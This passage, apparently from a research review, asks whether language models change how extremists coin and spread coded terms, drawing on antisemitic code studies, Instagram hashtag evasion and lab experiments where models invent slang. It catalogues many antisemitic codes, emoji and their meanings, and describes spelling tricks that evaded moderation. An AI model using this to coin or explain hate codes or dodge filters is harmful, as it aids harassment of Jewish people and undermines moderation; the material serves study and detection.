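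By 2023 some supporters had also developed a code in which 42 emoji stood for words such as "killing" and "ambush". Unlike broken text, the code was a real vocabulary that followers could not guess, so its creators had to distribute a key. They would still have had to do so with a language model's help.

### Emoji, numbers and innocent phrases since 2023

In 2025, VOX-Pol published a study by Gentile and Gomez O'Keefe of TikTok comments on a Daily Mail video of Elon Musk speaking after President Trump's inauguration that January. Musk had made a gesture that many viewers took for a Nazi salute, and people were arguing about what he meant by it. By 26 January the video had 131,000 comments. The researchers collected comments by hand and found some that simply praised Musk, some in German that referred to Hitler, some that set "us" against "them", and some in far-right code. The codes included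 numbers, symbols and emoji, such as a taco for Hispanic people.

Most of these codes were probably older than the video, which gave people who knew them a very large audience. The study therefore shows more about how newcomers learn a code from other commenters' explanations than about how anyone invents one. Because the researchers chose a single, exceptionally popular video, their findings don't show how common such explanations are on TikTok.

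The same speech also produced a new code. Musk told the audience "My heart goes out to you" as he made the gesture, and within days an antisemitic influencer used the phrase as the title of a music video about Hitler. ADL's *Coded Hate*, a 2025 survey of phrases, numbers and emoji that look harmless, includes the phrase among about 20 examples, along with the fire extinguisher emoji. In late 2023 Grzegorz Braun, a far-right member of the Polish parliament, used a fire extinguisher to put out the candles on a menorah there. Extremists began using the emoji almost immediately to mean "fighting back" against Jews. In both cases the code came from a news event, which was also how people learned what it meant.

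Other entries in the survey took years to become popular. "6 million cookies", a phrase that mocks the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust, dates to at least 2017, but Nick Fuentes, a white supremacist with a large online following, popularised it in 2019. "Noticing", which refers to noticing that powerful people are Jewish, came into use around 2019. Three years later, a coordinated campaign from 4chan made a related hashtag trend on Twitter. The number 271K refers to a false claim that only 271,000 Jews died in the Holocaust, so readers must know the conspiracy theory to understand the code.

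ADL stresses that most of these expressions are often used innocently and that only context can make them hateful. A moderator cannot ban every reference to fire extinguishers or juice boxes (some antisemites use the juice box emoji because "juice" sounds like "Jews"), so such codes can stay in use after their meaning is exposed, as "cosmopolitan" has.

In the survey, extremists used generative AI to illustrate existing codes, for example by making pictures of people attacking menorahs with fire extinguishers. Those images could help a code spread.

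### Invention, learning and exposure

In cases with a clear starting point, people came up with the code within days of what prompted it, and some boogaloo supporters had new groups running within hours. They reused a brand name, a film title, an emoji or a punctuation mark, which took no special skill, so a language model could hardly have saved them much time.

The time other people took to learn each code varied far more. The triple parentheses remained rare for two years, while thousands of boogaloo supporters picked up the CNN name in a week. These supporters already shared the joke and the enemy, and they had good reason to learn a new name because they had just lost their old one. Learning is therefore not always the slow stage, and the supply of new names could matter for a movement like this one, although the boogaloo groups did not run short of them.

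Evading moderators was rarely the only motive. Boogaloo supporters enjoyed annoying the news organisations whose names they took, and when the ADL wrote about this, they named groups after it too. One of their memes made fun of anyone who thought they cared what the movement was called. 4chan users have no accounts or lasting reputations, and Tuters and Hagen argue that these strangers prove they belong by using the latest version of a joke correctly. Codes that serve this purpose have to keep changing even without moderation.

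If members enjoy inventing coded jokes together, they may not want a language model to do it for them. But nobody on an anonymous board can tell where a joke came from, so one written by a model would have the same chance of catching on as any other.

Publicly exposing the codes had no consistent effect. It made the triple parentheses famous and may have done the same for the company names, but people kept using broken text much as before. Boogaloo activity on Facebook shrank after a ban, whereas publicity alone had mostly led groups to change their names. Journalists and monitoring groups may therefore help a code spread by explaining it, but if they kept quiet, its targets and most moderators would not be able to recognise it.

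### The codes nobody recorded

All these codes became known because they succeeded well enough for an outsider to notice. Failed ones leave few traces, especially on 4chan, which deletes posts after a few days or even minutes. Kantrowitz had to use an archive to reconstruct parts of the discussion about Operation Google. For *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump*, Hine, Onaolapo and colleagues (2016) collected over 8 million posts from 4chan's politics board in two and a half months. If one post in 10,000 had proposed a new code (an invented rate), there would have been about 800 attempts in that time, far more than the handful recorded in case histories.

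The durations are also unreliable because the known cases leave out the best-hidden codes, which nobody outside the group has recognised. Origins are often uncertain too. The first recorded use of a term may come long after it was coined, and by then it may be impossible to find the person who thought of it. The ADL, for example, says only that the cookies phrase dates to "at least 2017".

Famous cases also tend to be unusual. Operation Google involved one of the best-known companies in the world during a presidential election, and the TikTok comments appeared under a video with 70 million views. Most codes presumably start in more ordinary circumstances and spread or disappear without press coverage. To find out how many disappear, researchers have to collect every post on a forum and count the new words before they know which ones will spread.

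## Corpus studies of which new terms spread

No study of extremist codes has fully made such a count. Researchers have followed terms they already knew about, or have studied ordinary slang, where they can more fairly compare terms that spread with terms that didn't. In both cases people had plenty of new terms to choose from, and some extremist terms had existed for years before they spread.

### Four terms from fringe forums

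Benzoni describes lexical laundering in a study of posts from September 2025 to March 2026. The team's classifier, which had an F1 of 0.87, labelled about 305,000 of these posts as antisemitic. About a quarter of those came from 4chan, but the team had kept only 20 per cent of the posts it collected there because of limits on exporting data. Benzoni estimates that 4chan's real share was closer to 60 per cent.

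The most common antisemitism on 4chan was casual abuse, in which users accused one another of being Jewish. The site supplied 51 per cent of the 47,119 posts that abused another user, which Benzoni corrects to 84 per cent. Multiplying 4chan's posts by five and leaving the rest unchanged gives the same figure. However, the team had kept only 20 per cent of the posts from several other large sources as well as from 4chan, so 84 per cent is probably too high. Researchers could also get nearly everything they searched for from some platforms and very little from others, which makes any ranking of platforms unreliable.

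Benzoni then follows four terms that spread to different degrees. The one that spread least is a homophobic slur that 4chan users have attached to other words since the site's early days, sometimes to make antisemitic insults. Nearly three-quarters of the uses of these antisemitic compounds were on 4chan. Elsewhere, users took them up only on Gab, 8kun and Telegram, with just over 1,000 uses in total. In Benzoni's view, people who need plausible deniability avoid these words because nobody could mistake them for harmless slang.

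"Gorillion" is an invented number that Holocaust deniers use to mock the figure of six million. People had used it on forums at a fairly steady rate for years, but in October 2023, as the war in Gaza began, its use on X rose sharply while its use on 4chan hardly changed.

"Goyslop" comes from a conspiracy theory that Jewish elites feed everyone else unhealthy processed food. "Goy" is the Hebrew and Yiddish word for a non-Jew, but many people outside Jewish communities don't know it and may take "goyslop" for internet slang. People used the term almost only on forums until the end of 2023. Its use surged in late 2025, mostly on X. Benzoni also reports significant volume on Reddit, YouTube and Bluesky, although a chart caption in the same study describes the contributions from other platforms as minor.

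Health and wellness influencers helped spread "goyslop" to a wider audience. One used it in 37 videos in six months, and a single post drew 205,000 engagements. The word was also popular in the Make America Healthy Again movement, whose supporters already blamed elites for processed food. James Fishback, a candidate for governor of Florida, won applause at a campaign event when he used it to describe school cafeteria food. When people asked him about the word, he first claimed ignorance and then said he had used it "because it was funny". He denies being antisemitic.

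By then, some people still used the word to allege a Jewish plot and explained this to newcomers, while others used it just to mean junk food and, before long, junk entertainment. Benzoni sees the move to entertainment as an extension of the old claim that Jews control the media. But someone who lists energy drinks and a music app together may just think both are rubbish.

The suffix "-maxxing" spread furthest. It began on forums for incels, men who call themselves involuntarily celibate, where "looksmaxxing" meant improving one's appearance, sometimes through surgery. Influencers then brought it to TikTok as a term for self-improvement, and most people who use it there don't know where it came from. Extremists have since attached it to new words, as in "jewmaxxing". Benzoni measures its spread by Google searches for "maxxing", which were negligible until 2023 and peaked in early 2026. Searches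 are a poor measure of how many people use a word, because people look up words they don't understand.

### Do deniable terms travel further?

Benzoni concludes that overt terms stall while deniable ones spread. The four cases fit this claim, but Benzoni chose them to illustrate different stages of spread, so they were almost certain to fit. A fair test would start with every term that appeared on a forum in a given year. Raters who didn't know what became of the terms would judge how innocent each one looked, and researchers would then check which ones had spread.

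The four cases include only one overt term and no deniable term that failed, though such terms do exist. In 2016, 4chan users substituted innocent-looking company names for slurs, but use of those names peaked in less than two weeks. "Gorillion" was as deniable in 2022 as in late 2023, so its deniability can't explain why it spread when it did. The homophobic suffix may have stalled partly because mainstream platforms remove slurs, which would leave fewer examples for the team to find.

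*From Red-Pilled to Jew-Pilled*, by the Blue Square Alliance Against Hate, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, gives independent counts of several antisemitic terms. Since January 2023 the Alliance has tracked about 3,200 mentions of "jewmaxxing" and 7,800 of "jew-pilled", which describes somebody who has come to believe in hidden Jewish influence. Over the same period it tracked 15,800 mentions of two words that join "Zio" to crude insults for women. These two words are obviously abusive, yet people have used them steadily since October 2024.

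Those two words look like a counterexample to Benzoni's claim, although users could say they are insulting a political view, not Jews. That deniability is weaker than what "goyslop" offers, because the insult is obvious. If it still counts as deniability, few terms are overt enough to test the claim. The mention counts also include innocent uses, as when some Jewish users say "jewmaxxing" to mean going to more services or community events.

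A term might also spread because it is easy to use in many different sentences, which seems to help ordinary slang. In *Making "fetch" happen*, Stewart and Eisenstein (2017) analysed 1.6 billion Reddit comments from June 2013 to May 2016. They compared 1,120 nonstandard words that became more common, such as "lmao" and "shitpost", with 530 that people took up briefly and then abandoned.

For each word, the researchers counted the different three-word sequences in which it appeared. Common words appear in more of these, so they compared each word's count with the number its frequency would predict. They also measured how widely a word had spread among users, discussion threads and sections of Reddit. Words that people used in a wider range of phrases grew faster and lasted longer. Spread among users mattered less than earlier researchers had thought.

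Both effects were small. Over two years, the range of phrases explained about 1.3 per cent of the variation in growth, and the spread among users explained 0.4 per cent. A word's starting frequency explained 21 per cent, largely because rare words have more room to grow. Most of the variation was unexplained, so even with data on billions of words it is hard to predict which new word will succeed.

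Terms that fit into many phrases may spread more easily, which could explain some of the spread that Benzoni attributes to deniability. People can attach "-maxxing" to almost anything, and "goyslop" moved from food to television. But the homophobic suffix is just as flexible and still stopped spreading, which supports either Benzoni's explanation or the simpler one that platforms removed it.

Stewart and Eisenstein's figures do not give a survival rate for new words, because their study covered only the 100,000 most common words on Reddit. A word that three people tried and dropped would not appear. The study also left out names and any word that a newspaper might print. This excludes old words with a new hidden meaning, such as "noticing", which are among the most deniable codes.

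New words also tend to appear around topics that are growing in popularity. Ryskina, Gormley and colleagues (2026), in *From sunblock to softblock*, found this pattern both in published writing and on Twitter, though perhaps less strongly on Twitter. The timing of "gorillion" fits the pattern quite well, except that the word already existed and was only reaching a new audience.

### Who starts the codes and who explains them

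Researchers in journalism, statistics and computer science at American University study how antisemitic terms develop. Three of them write in The Conversation's *Uncovering coded antisemitism online takes both human expertise and AI automation* that new terms tend to come from a small set of leaders or influencers in antisemitic circles online, whose communities then adopt or drop them. "Cultural Marxism", which began as a claim that Jewish intellectuals were undermining Western culture, became widely used, while "Jew jab", which referred to a supposed Jewish plot behind COVID-19 vaccines, soon disappeared.

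These two examples also fit Benzoni's claim, since only the term that failed mentions Jews. But "Jew jab" depended on a topic that most people stopped talking about after the pandemic. The team started with 46 terms from the American Jewish Committee's glossary and found 24 more in posts. The article doesn't report how many terms failed, or how the researchers established that a few people start most terms.

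If this is right, a new term needs a prominent person to promote it, and a language model can't supply that person's standing. An influencer could still ask a model for ideas and post the best one. Codes from 4chan are harder to explain this way, because its users are anonymous.

The team's earlier paper, *Using LLMs to discover emerging coded antisemitic hate-speech in extremist social media* (2024), starts from the hypothesis that coded terms lead to more coded terms, because people derive or invent a new code when they can't express a new idea with existing ones. The researchers therefore look for unfamiliar terms in contexts similar to those of known codes and pass them to human monitors. This should catch terms like "Jewmaxxing". The method would probably miss a code used in an entirely new context, so the resulting list would make codes look more closely related than they are.

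Somebody also has to explain what a code means. Weinberg, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, looked for these explanations in two Reddit forums devoted to QAnon, the conspiracy theory that a secret group of Satan-worshipping child abusers controls the world. They searched 1.26 million posts from December 2017 to September 2018 for explicit terms, which referred directly to Jews or Zionism, and for implicit terms. The implicit terms, such as "globalist", "cabal" and "Rothschild", appear often in antisemitic conspiracy theories but do not refer directly to Jews.

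Explicit terms appeared in 0.66 per cent of posts and implicit ones in 8.6 per cent. Among the 34,500 people who posted, 6.84 per cent used explicit terms and another 27.95 per cent used only implicit ones. More than half of the posts with an explicit term also contained an implicit one, compared with about 8 per cent of the other posts. Weinberg and colleagues call these mixed posts a "Rosetta stone", because in them people openly identify "the bankers" or "the cabal" as Jews. Readers can then apply that meaning when they see the same words elsewhere.

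There were 4,466 mixed posts, or about one in 280. If those were enough for readers to learn the code, a forum needs very little explicit material, and a few enthusiasts can write all of it. UC Irvine's *Multi-university study maps link between explicit and implicit antisemitic content* (2025) reports that nearly all users who posted explicit terms also posted implicit ones.

These figures probably overstate how many users meant anything antisemitic. The most common implicit terms were "deep state" and "pedophile", in that order, and QAnon supporters had many reasons to use both without thinking of Jews. The explicit list also included ordinary words such as "Jew" and "Hebrew". Longer posts are more likely to contain a term from each list, and the statistical test did not account for length. The researchers did not check whether people who read a mixed post later began to use its codes, so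 the posts show only that people could have learned the codes this way.

### What happened when Instagram blocked hashtags

People can quickly produce new spellings when a platform moderates their posts. The best-known evidence comes from Instagram users who posted in favour of eating disorders. This community was not extremist, and many of its members were ill, so it is comparable only in how wording changes under moderation.

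Instagram blocked searches for some hashtags used by pro-eating-disorder communities and put warnings on others. In *#thyghgapp* (2016), Stevie Chancellor and colleagues at Georgia Tech examined 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 and found nearly 700 altered spellings of 17 moderated hashtags, an average of about 40 each. The spellings grew more complicated over time, and posts that used them received 15 to 30 per cent more likes and comments than posts with the original tags.

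Chancellor's explanation in Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016) is that a search now brought up many similar tags, which gave people more to look at. Posts with the variants also discussed self-harm, isolation and suicide more often. But the people who took the trouble to use altered spellings may have been the most committed members, who would have been more active anyway. Without a similar community that Instagram didn't moderate, the figures can't show how much of the difference moderation caused.

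*#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017) followed the same community through more than two million posts. Altered spellings became more frequent and moved further from the originals. Newcomers led this change by adopting the most extreme spellings as they joined. Like the broken text of Islamic State supporters, these spellings did not require newcomers to learn a code.

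Almost 700 variants appeared years before chatbots could write them. A language model could produce more, but so could a simple program that swapped letters. New terms in this kind of algospeak were already easy to invent and learn, so the number in use probably depended mostly on how hard Instagram tried to block them.

### Words that language models favour

Researchers have good evidence that people pick up vocabulary from language models, though so far only for words that already existed. ChatGPT used to favour certain words, most famously "delve". Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues tested whether people had begun to say these words in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024). They have since extended the study to podcasts published up to April 2026, and it now covers 737,083 hours of conversation. They tried to exclude scripted speech,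 since ChatGPT might have written the script.

For each word, the researchers built a comparison from words that ChatGPT does not favour and whose use had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, the share of science and technology podcast episodes containing "delve" had risen to about 44 per cent above its comparison. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly.

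"Delve" then fell to 15 per cent below its comparison. By then, people had begun to joke about it as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it less. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" attracted less attention and stayed more common. The decline of "delve" resembles what Tuters and Hagen describe on 4chan, where users drop an expression once outsiders adopt it.

The team also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The researchers had told the chatbot to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the players described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the other synonym 23 per cent. Only 15 of the 496 noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

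Other studies have found weaker effects. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) compared 22 million words of unscripted science and technology podcasts from before and after 2022. Of 20 words associated with AI, 14 became more common, but only five of the increases were statistically significant, and "crucial" and "realm" fell significantly. Synonyms of the 20 words showed no clear overall change. "Meticulous" rose from roughly 5 uses to 11, which could easily be chance. A study of rare codes would have the same problem with small counts.

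Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, had already found more of these words in talks at machine learning conferences, where speakers may have read from scripts. The effect also extends beyond English. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, searched news writing for the 20 words that an OpenAI model most overused in each language. Their use rose by 15.1 per cent on average between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, while use of comparison words fell by 4.5 per cent. Journalists may have published model-written text, so the increase does not necessarily mean that anyone's own vocabulary had changed.

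Juzek notes that many of the words were already becoming slightly more common before ChatGPT, and suggests that AI is amplifying existing trends rather than starting them. This effect may not last. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) tracked 80 such words in academic articles. Their use generally rose sharply up to 2024, but 30 of them became less common in 2025.

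English speakers already knew what "delve" meant, and ChatGPT repeated it to more than 100 million people. A new code word that a chatbot gives to one extremist has neither advantage, so the speech studies provide little evidence about newly coined codes. They are more relevant to old codes, because they suggest that people may start to use a familiar word simply because they keep seeing it. However, none of the studies tested hateful language or automated posts.

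### What held the codes back, and the missing count

Extremists in these studies did not seem to lack terms. Both "gorillion" and "goyslop" were in use on forums for years before they reached a large audience. Benzoni writes that the process produces new terms faster than blocklists can catch them, but gives no figure for how many appear in a month. Moderators would have had years to add these two words to a blocklist if anyone had thought it worthwhile. Coining a term a day sooner, as in the hypothetical six-month cycle earlier, would matter even less when the term took years to spread.

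The two words spread when a war, a political movement or a popular influencer gave outsiders a reason to use them. Language models can't easily create such occasions, but they could help people take advantage of one by writing posts or explaining the term. The Instagram variants didn't need one because any reader could understand them. A shortage of terms might still hold back a group that has to replace its codes every week, but none of these studies followed such a group.

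None of these studies provides a yearly count of new coded terms before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which would be the most direct evidence on whether language models have changed the supply.

| Study | Period | What the researchers tracked |
|---|---|---|
| Chancellor and colleagues | 2011–2014 | Altered spellings of 17 hashtags |
| Stewart and Eisenstein | 2013–2016 | Ordinary slang on Reddit |
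| Weinberg and colleagues | 2017–2018 | Listed antisemitic terms in two forums |
| Yakura and colleagues | 2017–2026 | Existing words in podcasts |
| Blue Square Alliance Against Hate | From January 2023 | Mentions of chosen terms |
| Benzoni | September 2025–March 2026, with longer charts for three terms | Antisemitic posts and four chosen terms |

Studies of the words that language models favour have data from before and after 2022, but they cover only words that already existed. Benzoni's charts also go back before 2022, but they track terms that had already spread, and nothing in the study suggests that a language model coined any of them.

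Even a long series of word counts would not fully show how a term spread. *Identifiability of Neologism Dynamics from Aggregate Corpus Counts* (Area, Moreno-Sandoval and Porta-Zamorano, 2026) shows mathematically that a word's count combines how many people use it, how often they use it and how much of their writing the researchers collect. A thousand mentions could come from a thousand people or from 50 accounts that each posted the word 20 times. If those accounts were automated, people might not have adopted the word at all.

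Word counts also don't show how fast people take up a term and drop it. Suppose one code gains 30 new users a month for every 100 it has and loses 20, while another gains 12 and loses 2. Both grow by 10 per cent a month, and while they are still rare their curves look the same. If language models helped people learn codes faster but also made them tire of codes sooner, the totals might not change. Area and colleagues had this problem with 144 new Spanish words in newspapers, where very different rates of adoption and abandonment fitted the data almost equally well. Researchers would need to follow individual accounts to measure the two rates separately.

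A useful count of new coded terms would have to cover the same forums for years, apply the same definition of a code throughout and include terms that never spread. It would also have to allow for better detection, because monitoring teams now use language models and might find more codes after 2022 even if extremists invented no more than before.

Other events close to ChatGPT's release also make the effect of language models hard to isolate. Elon Musk took over Twitter in October 2022, a month before the release, and Weinberg and colleagues write that antisemitic content there rose sharply after he relaxed moderation. The war in Gaza began a year after the takeover. To separate the effect of language models from the effects of these events, researchers would need a comparison group that used the same platforms and followed the same news but hardly used the models, and it is difficult to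 think of one.

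## Laboratory tests of models that coin words

In a laboratory, researchers know which words came from a language model, which they can't tell from following a forum. They have had models invent slang, take creativity tests and agree on names with one another. None of these tests was designed to produce extremist codes, and they mostly provide evidence about the first of the four claims, that models can coin usable terms.

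### Slang from two models

Wu and Sun (2025), in *How do Language Models Generate Slang*, compared 9,115 entries from the Online Slang Dictionary with 58,197 slang uses generated with OpenAI's GPT-4o and a small version of Meta's Llama-3, both from 2024. Each use consisted of a term, a definition and an example sentence containing the term. In some runs the researchers supplied a definition from the dictionary, and in others the model also chose the meaning. They asked for made-up words in some runs and existing words with new meanings in others, and left the choice open in the rest.

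When they could either make up a word or reuse an existing one, both models mostly made up words, whereas the dictionary has a more even mix. This matters because codes such as "noticing" reuse ordinary words. The paper's figure of only "3 coinages out of 1,000 generations" for GPT-4o is almost certainly a slip for three reused words. The sentences around it describe a strong leaning towards made-up words, and a random sample of five terms from these runs includes "jugglework", "techtime" and "cringeflash". A sample of five would almost never contain three made-up words if there were only 3 in 1,000.

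Wu and Sun then compared the words on four measures. A program split each made-up word into its likely parts, so "quarkflunk" counts as two. For compounds, they used embeddings to measure how far the whole word's meaning was from the meanings of its parts. For existing words, they measured how far the new meaning was from the average of the old ones. A third language model estimated how surprising each reused word was in its sentence.

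| Average | People | GPT-4o, meaning supplied | GPT-4o, free meaning | Llama-3, free meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts per made-up word | 2.03 | 2.44 | 2.63 | 1.70 |
| Distance of a compound's meaning from its parts | 1.29 | 1.28 | 1.25 | 1.29 |
| Distance of a new meaning from the old ones | 1.14 | 1.23 | 1.23 | 1.22 |
| Surprise in context | 28.7 | 27.5 | 26.3 | 30.6 |

GPT-4o's made-up words had more parts than people's, but having more parts doesn't make a word better. The program found five parts in "sploodlekabob", GPT-4o's term for a delightful combination of foods, and most of them mean nothing. The second row is weak evidence because the differences are small and an appendix labels its examples of high and low scores the opposite way from the main text.

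The distance between new and old meanings varied much more among people's slang than among the models'. It was smallest, at 0.97, for slang so conventional that Wiktionary lists the meaning without marking it as informal, and 1.18 for slang that Wiktionary doesn't record. The comparison is partly circular, because once a dictionary lists a slang meaning, that meaning counts as one of the "old" ones and pulls their average towards itself. With that caveat, the figures might suggest that people prefer terms whose new meaning is close to the old one, and that the models overshoot.

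Human slang was often about sex or money and included a lot of swearing. When GPT-4o chose the meanings itself, its slang was about excitement, laughter and energy. Wu and Sun suggest that safety training steers models away from offensive subjects. But when the researchers supplied the meanings, GPT-4o also produced terms for taboo subjects, such as "zucchini zip" for a penis, so its default topics don't show what it would write on request.

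Some of GPT-4o's supposedly new slang was already in use with those meanings, including "doomscroll" for endlessly reading bad news and "sloshed" for drunk. The output was also repetitive. In one trial at default settings, 1,000 generations contained only 353 different pairs of a term and a meaning. After the researchers made the output more random, the first 1,000 generations contained 765 usable and distinct entries. A model can therefore quickly produce a long list of terms, but the list may contain far fewer different ideas.

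### A creativity test for students and models

In *A Comparative Approach to Assessing Linguistic Creativity*, Dinu, Florescu and Resceanu (2025) gave the same test to 24 students and 20 language models. The students were 19 to 25 years old and studied English, but none was a native speaker. Four of the models took the test a second time on more random settings and were counted again, for a total of 24.

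Four of the eight tasks involved making words, such as a name for a person who relies completely on chatbots, or words to do with dogs. The other four involved figurative language, such as a new name for angry small dogs, or a harsher and a milder expression for "gossiper". Each participant gave 48 answers, for a total of 2,304.

An automatic scoring tool that uses GPT-4 rated how original the answers were. The researchers also scored elaboration, which the tool measured by word count, and flexibility, meaning how much a participant's answers to the same item differed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models averaged 0.52 and the students 0.48. The models' lead was statistically significant for originality and flexibility but not for elaboration.

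The two groups' scores overlapped considerably. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, scored highest at 0.64 and the best student scored 0.56, but the lowest score in each group was 0.43. The scoring tool was also built on a language model, so it may favour answers written by language models, although earlier research found that its ratings agreed closely with people's.

Students scored higher on the harsher and milder expressions, 0.33 against 0.29, but the gap is small and the paper reports no significance test for individual tasks. This task is probably the closest to coded language, since it requires saying the same thing in a different tone.

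Dinu and colleagues also measured how much each participant's answers differed from everyone else's. Students took 15 of the top 24 places, which hints at less variety among the models. But chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 15 per cent of the time, and both the most and the least distinctive participants were students. The models' overall creativity scores varied more than the students'.

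The students and models differed more clearly in the answers themselves. For angry small dogs, many models used the same words, such as "tiny", "furry" and "tornado", while one student wrote "electrocuted hotdogs". Students also broke the rules of word formation more often, for instance by adding "-ish" to a verb to make "scrollish". The most distinctive student, who coined "barkative", got only a middling creativity score.

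### Why a good word may not catch on

Wu and Sun concluded that models have not fully captured how people make slang, whereas the models in the other study beat people at making words. Both conclusions can be right, because the human words were at different stages of adoption. The dictionary contained words that people had used enough for somebody to record them, so it left out most failures. The students invented their words on the spot, in a classroom and in a foreign language. A model could easily outdo the students and still rarely produce a word that anyone would repeat.

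People also need an occasion and a reason to use a well-formed word, as 4chan users had with "Google" in 2016. "Snifftacular", which one of the models in the creativity test coined, is more inventive, but few people would have a use for it. It would also stand out, which is a disadvantage in a code word.

Neither study asked readers to work out what the new words meant, so neither tested whether insiders would understand a term that outsiders miss. Fillies and colleagues tested comprehension, but only with language models as readers.

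### Newer models and Korean words

Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026), in *KoAGE*, came closer to testing adoption by comparing words invented by models with new words that Korean speakers already use. They tested 21 models released over several years up to 2026. In one task, a model received the parts of a real word and had to put them together. The researchers used only words that the model had failed to define, to make it less likely that it was reciting its training data.

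In 63 per cent of cases, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 produced the exact word that people use, compared with 16 per cent for the much older GPT-3.5. Across the models, 82 per cent of the answers were formed by the same method as the human word, such as joining two words or shortening them. But assembling a word from the right parts is easier than inventing one, because somebody has already chosen the parts.

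In another task, four copies of a model played members of an online community over twelve episodes. The researchers reconstructed the settings in which 25 real words arose, but did not tell the models to coin anything. Afterwards they asked each copy separately whether a name had emerged, and counted a word as shared if at least two copies gave it. GPT-3.5 never produced a shared word, GPT-4o produced one in 20 per cent of sessions, and the commercial models of 2025 and 2026 did so in 65 to 100 per cent.

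Those high figures depended on hints. When Kim and colleagues let three of the models simply talk, a shared word emerged in 8 to 24 per cent of sessions. Detailed characters and a social setting raised this to between 38 and 84 per cent, and a sentence listing ways to form Korean words raised it to about 90 per cent. That sentence also seems to have affected the kind of word coined, since 32 per cent of the communities' words were abbreviations, twice the share among human words.

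GPT-5.6's communities arrived at the real Korean word in 47 per cent of sessions. That is impressive if those words weren't in the model's training data, but the model's failure to define a word doesn't prove that the word was absent. The sample is also small, and the study excludes existing words that gained new meanings.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether models could understand new words. The commercial models could define 11 per cent of words that appeared after their training ended, and 31 per cent when shown one sentence containing the word. A new word is therefore hard for a model to understand at first, but anyone who uses it in public provides some of the context needed to decode it.

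### How groups of models agree on a name

To study how copies of a language model come to share a term, researchers use the naming game, in which pairs of players try to choose the same name. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) used groups of 24 agents, each a copy of the same model with a record of its last five games. In every game, two randomly paired agents each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't.

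Nobody told the agents that they belonged to a larger group, and the group got no reward for agreeing. Even so, the agents settled on a single shared letter with all four models tested, and with three of them did so within about 15 rounds of 24 games each. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups choosing from all 26 letters.

Given the whole alphabet, the agents settled on A, which individual agents already tended to choose. Groups also came to favor certain letters when individual agents favored none, because agents reacted differently to the same pattern of wins and losses depending on which letter had won.

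Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that larger groups were more predictable. They had agents choose between two words, and simulated very large groups using each model's probability of picking each word. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. If automated accounts ever agreed on codes in this way, a moderator with the same model might be able to predict some of the codes.

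Flint Ashery and colleagues also got groups of agents to abandon a settled convention by adding enough agents that always used a rival letter. The share needed ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter, compared with about 25 per cent in an earlier experiment with people. A few persistent automated accounts might therefore change the vocabulary of other automated accounts, but these figures don't show that they could change people's vocabulary.

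Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the conventions were spontaneous. They described the game to 14 models, and most identified it as a coordination game and repeating a successful choice as the best move. The models may have been reproducing what they had learned from research papers.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that the models treated the game as having only two players. If every pair had stuck to its first successful letter, the group would never have agreed. This is a good answer to the claim that the models followed a memorised script. But as *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) points out, the scoring rewards matching, and researchers already knew that such rewards produce conventions. Forum members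 get no points for using the same word and may prefer to show off a new one.

The agents in the naming game also picked words from a list rather than inventing them. In *Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models* (2026), five agents made up words for unfamiliar objects over 200 rounds. Most of the words disappeared and a few became dominant, much as Benzoni reports for vocabulary coined on 4chan.

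Other recent experiments suggest that agreement depends heavily on the models and their goals. When *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) mixed models from seven families in naming games, they settled on the stronger model's choice. By contrast, *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) reports that for most of the freely downloadable models it tested, the groups that agreed were smaller when the models could communicate than when they couldn't.

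In *GlossoGen*, Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents a fictional rescue task in which long messages used up time. Stronger models developed a shorthand that looked little like English, but only if they could discuss it between rounds. Newcomers then learned the shorthand by seeing it used, and did better the more rounds they had seen. Even a weaker model that couldn't develop a shorthand picked up some of it. But the agents shared a task and had no reason to hide anything. Cai and colleagues used language models to simulate users under moderation, and found that indirect communication improved with repetition in artificial scenarios unrelated to extremism.

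### People and models in the same group

Agreement among copies of a model may be a poor guide to how people respond to that model. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) tested pairs in which one partner described an abstract figure so that the other could pick it from a grid. Each pair was made up of two people, two copies of GPT-5, or one person and one copy of GPT-5.

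Over 50 turns, the human pairs cut their descriptions from 20 words to 6 while their accuracy rose from 81 to 93 per cent. The GPT-5 pairs' accuracy rose from 56 to 99 per cent, but they still used 56 words per description. Mixed pairs improved only from 54 to about 70 per cent. People mostly compared the figures to familiar things, such as an ice skater, whereas GPT-5 tended to list their geometric parts.

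Jones and colleagues then instructed GPT-5 to use short comparisons, as people do. Its messages became as brief as people's, but mixed pairs were still less accurate than human pairs. A model can evidently imitate the style of a private vocabulary without reproducing the associations that make it easy to understand. This would matter less if a person used the model only for suggestions and chose the ones that friends would understand.

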